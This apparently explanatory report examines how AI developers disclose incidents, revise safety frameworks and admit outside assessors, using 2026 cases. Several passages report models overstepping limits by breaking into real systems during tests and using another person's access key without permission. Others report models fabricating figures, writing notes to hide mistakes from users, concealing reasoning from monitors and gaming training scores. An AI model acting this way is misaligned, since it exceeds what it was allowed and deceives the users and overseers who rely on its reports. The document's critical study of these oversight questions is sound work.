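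Anthropic attributed the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment, and critics objected to calling this the cause of the incident. An open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they broke into them. If a wrong setting was the only cause, the developer can respond by checking its settings before each test. But if the models were also too willing to attack whatever they could reach, the next wrong setting will lead to the same result unless the developer changes how it trains them.

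The critics had the better argument. Anthropic's own later account named two faults in the models as well as the security failure. OpenAI's agents had to get through several barriers, while Anthropic's had an open connection, but both targeted real systems to complete a test.

Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents. Like Anthropic, they did so months after the events, according to The Indian Express. Such delays harm everyone else. If a developer had published a case like this in the spring, OpenAI's on-call staff might have taken the June alert more seriously.

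### OpenAI's regular reports

By September, OpenAI was under pressure to disclose more. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI had also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

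On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of unexpected or unauthorised model behavior. Cases ready for disclosure should appear within six business days, and those needing a closer look within 12, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Complicated cases, especially those involving other companies, follow a slower track. The Hugging Face incident would have been one of these, so the short deadlines would not have applied to the most important case. The deadlines are voluntary and separate from the legal ones.

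The first six reports covered behavior going back to October 2025. In one case, a model that could not find some earnings figures used someone else's access key without permission, then made the figures up. In another, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves notes during training with instructions to hide mistakes from the user. The Free Press Journal reports that such notes appeared in about 2% of the model's internal summaries.

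The 2% figure is more useful than another striking example because OpenAI can measure it again in the next model and check whether its fix worked. Most of the reports are not meant for such comparisons, and OpenAI warned that they describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often models misbehave.

The selection rule has the same limitation. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behavior, and findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This keeps the reports short and interesting, but it can leave out repeats, which matter if the company thought it had fixed the problem. One of OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the wiki case was that it resembled behavior the company had already reported. OpenAI could publish a quarterly count of repeats without writing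 a full report on each.

### How frameworks change

Some lessons are too broad to address with a new setting or alert, so the developer has to revise its safety framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, loosened the policy by dropping the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.2, in April, tightened it by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy is getting stronger.

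Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work, including the central log of critical AI development and the stronger internal testing described earlier. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as binding, so it can aim higher than it could safely promise and drop a project that turns out to be useless. It can also replace a goal it is about to miss with an easier one. Readers can tell these two changes apart only if the original goal and date stay visible beside the new ones.

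OpenAI faces a similar problem with its Preparedness Framework, which it is rewriting while its models approach or cross the existing thresholds. Some of those thresholds may well be out of date, and a company learns most about a threshold's faults when a model is about to reach it. However, the company also has the most to gain from moving the threshold at that point.

### Learning or lowering the standard?

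Loosening a rule can be reasonable, for example when a developer finds that a safeguard never worked or that a test blocks harmless models. Four things help distinguish this kind of learning from a gradual decline in standards: a stated reason, new evidence, a log of what changed, and a review by someone who does not gain from the change.

Suppose engineers at Heron's developer are tired of pausing work at night. They could ask for more time to investigate alerts, or they could remove a common source of false alarms.

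| Test | Proposal A: extend the 30-minute limit to two hours | Proposal B: stop sending alerts caused by one broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Too many pauses at night | The tool caused 30 of the last 50 alerts |
| New evidence | The last four alerts were harmless | Engineers traced all 30 alerts to the same fault |
| Change log | The new limit overwrites the old one | The log keeps both rules, the date and an end date for the exception |
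| Reviewer | The head of engineering, whose staff would get more sleep | The head of risk, who is not on the night rota |

Both proposals would reduce the number of pauses, but only the second passes all four tests. The evidence for the first is especially weak. If 1 alert in 10 is serious, four harmless ones in a row will still happen about 66% of the time:

0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

Anthropic's version 3.0 gets a mixed result. The company published the change and gave its reasons. Some of the evidence was new, because Anthropic had spent more than two years learning which requirements distorted its safety work, but the argument about competitors was older. The review was the weakest part, because independent critics such as Williams and Freund assessed a version that Anthropic had already adopted.

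OpenAI could make the changes to its thresholds easier to judge by classifying Astra under both the old and new versions. If a model that might be "Critical" under the old version were only "High" under the new one, OpenAI would have to explain what it had learned about the danger since August.

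## How well does it work, and how can outsiders tell?

Outsiders have to ask separately whether a developer's written process is good, whether the company follows it, and whether it lowers risk. Staff may ignore a well-written process or follow a badly designed one exactly. Even a good process that everyone follows may prevent little harm if the danger comes from something nobody thought to test. Outsiders know most about the written process, because the companies publish it.

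### Grading the documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based the criteria on work by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Each framework got a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

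Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. For example, OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but 0% for having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 10% and 75% on the same criteria. A company that copied OpenAI's group and Anthropic's officer role would score 90% and 75%.

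The study first appeared in December 2025, and these are the figures from its 2026 revision.

| Area | Median score | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance suggests that companies could improve quickly by copying one another. Boards, risk officers and auditors have a long history in other industries, and at least one AI company has already written a good rule for most of what the criteria cover. In risk analysis, even a company that copied everyone's best work would score only 39%, so some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A regulator could reasonably require every developer to have an internal auditor next year, but requiring a reliable probability that a model will escape human control would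 achieve much less, because no company knows how to calculate one.

Some of the highest-scoring provisions may also be easier to write than to follow. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the most capable AI developers. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for both its management risk committee and its external audits. Nobody knows how that committee would act if a model worth billions of dollars were awaiting its approval. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, also helped G42 write its framework.

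Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. xAI's August 2025 version dropped a promise that outside experts would test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three councils with "appropriate governance function". Its threshold for automated research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version refers only to "historical rates". METR could calculate that Anthropic was at 1.97 against a threshold of 2, but nobody could make a similar comparison with Google DeepMind's new wording.

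These changes may have been only to the documents, since a company can simplify its public policy while making its internal practice stricter. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### What a score leaves out

The study scores documents, and a company may do more or less than its document promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its testing, although its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A framework can also earn credit for describing a process that works badly. For instance, a company can get credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. Two of the documents are out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy after the assessment ended and OpenAI has since added its governance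 framework.

Low scores may partly reflect legal advice, because graders reward very specific promises, which a cautious lawyer would delete. ZURB, a design firm, recounts a lawyer's warning that someone could accuse a company of deceptive marketing if it makes such a promise and fails to keep it.

More recent ratings cover more than the frameworks. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on their policies, disclosures and other safety practices, giving Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Guidelight AI Standards, where Steven Adler is chief scientist, graded five developers in August on their published plans for containing an escaped model. ZURB reports that OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took, while Anthropic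 and Meta scored lowest. A company's conduct is better evidence than a document, but OpenAI could show how it responds only because its models had escaped.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Someone has to look inside a company to find out whether it follows its process. For years, though, outsiders mainly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this testing as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

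This kind of testing can miss the final version of a system. In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

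Anthropic later pledged to give independent evaluators the same access its employees have, and on 12 September Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Zvi Mowshowitz, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

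| Assessor | Question | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Some unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehavior that tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model and records from its training, tests and monitoring | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring is under discussion |
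| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, some internal tests and safety cases | Six weeks from early December, without pay; a longer study planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI fix faults? | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

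#### What the assessors may publish

Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce and Apollo may both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

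The rule is stricter for conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot review that summer, and OpenAI widened the system's coverage. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose redactions. Publication terms have improved since then, but assessors have to negotiate them each time because none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators publish without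 interference.

The principles OpenAI set out in September also include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that staff skipped a required review, since publishing that would not help anyone break in.

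#### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

The outside assessors of OpenAI don't appear to have the same access as its employees. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to.

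Mowshowitz reports similar criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators need.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. That is a good reason to screen evaluators and keep their laptops on the premises, but a weaker reason to choose which employees they interview, since an evaluator whom OpenAI trusts with an unreleased model can presumably talk to an engineer.

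The choice of evidence can matter more than the amount. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, misses its 30-minute deadline for 5% of serious alerts. An assessor who checks 60 alerts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the developer picks the 60 alerts, the assessor may find no breaches however many there are. The same is true of interviews with employees the developer picks.

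More access would also not help much without enough people to use it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Outside testing can create risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Testing inside OpenAI's own secure environment could reduce that danger, but it would also make the testing less independent.

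Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might notice an ignored alert in the monitoring records, and Transluce might find a safety case with a missing section. But nobody is assigned to check, for example, whether the right people saw the test results before each release. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer to this kind of check.

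#### Anthropic's equivalent

METR's 11-week study is the closest Anthropic has come so far to an outside check on whether its employees follow safety rules, but the study measured how fast the company's models were improving.

On that narrower question, the yearly outside check of Anthropic's compliance with its policy provides more direct evidence than any of OpenAI's four assessments, although it is much less ambitious.

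### Evidence from banks

The effect of risk management on actual harm is easier to study in banking, which has many companies, long records and a crisis that hit all of them at once. In *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at each of a set of US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. For an earlier version of the study, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

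Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better financial results and lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses). Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, companies with a stronger risk function in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets afterwards.

Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers, in which case the managers would have done little to reduce the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for each company's size, profitability and governance, and for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also controlled for permanent differences between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself in other years. Something else could still have changed a company's risk-taking and its risk management at the same time,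 such as the arrival of a more careful chief executive.

The result fits the British parliamentary commission's complaint about the low status of banks' risk staff, since Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong and independent risk functions were, not whether they existed. Their study is therefore a good argument for giving an AI company's head of risk real authority.

Evidence from banks is a limited guide to how much harm a strong risk function would prevent at an AI company. A bank's risk managers can study decades of unpaid loans, while an AI company's risk managers have to judge abilities that no earlier model had. Banks with strong risk functions also earned more, so their shareholders had a reason to want strong risk functions. Much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company, so a strong risk function could make the public safer while costing the company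 money. Executives would then have more reason to weaken it.

Researchers will also struggle to repeat the study with AI companies because there are so few of them. Suppose three developers have a strong risk function and three don't, and that having one halves a developer's yearly chance of a severe accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.3 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The most likely outcome is no accidents in either group, and outsiders then couldn't tell whether the risk functions had worked.

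### The record of 2026

Without that kind of evidence, outsiders can check whether findings about risk change what companies do. The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that they do, because the companies lost time and sales by pausing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some evaluations after its models broke into real systems during tests.

Pauses that come before any harm are stronger evidence that the process works, since almost any company would stop work after attacking another firm. Of the eight pauses and holds compared earlier, four followed at least partly from an incident, and the other four came from test results or from a judgement that safety work had to catch up. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority too often, for example, is what one would hope for from a working process.

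The earlier Astra model had a more mixed outcome. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that threshold and said it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The finding slowed the release and changed its terms but did not prevent it. Releasing Astra could be the right decision if the restrictions work well, but outsiders have little information about how well they work.

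The incidents suggest the opposite. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 cases that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. By early August, Meta had become the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026).

Counts like these are hard to interpret while companies are expanding their monitoring. If Heron's developer monitored 40% of its agents' work last year and 80% this year, it would find about twice as many incidents even if the agents' behavior hadn't changed. Incidents that recur after a fix are more informative. OpenAI had two such repeats, in July and September, and its monitors caught the second far sooner. The company had become much better at noticing these events, but was not yet good at preventing them or stopping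 them quickly.

### What employees fear

Employees see evidence that outsiders don't. In November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

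The sources' main technical concerns were that reinforcement learning can teach models to game their scores and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The second concern is especially serious for risk management because monitors, safety cases and outside assessments all rely partly on what models write about their own intentions. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* adds that sources described tests in which the models were difficult, and at times impossible, to control.

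Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under consideration is offering the most advanced systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. That would reduce misuse by the public but leave the risks of internal use.

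Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a journalist. But a few have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

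eWeek reports that Coxon feared competition could eventually push even a careful developer to accept greater risks, though he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners. An audit of whether staff follow the safety framework would not detect that problem, because the company could change the framework first.

A regular survey would show how widespread such fears are. Every three months, an outside firm could ask all staff at Heron's developers, anonymously, whether they would release their company's strongest model today and whether managers act on safety concerns. If the firm published the percentages, outsiders could see whether confidence was rising or falling and compare the answers with executives' public statements.
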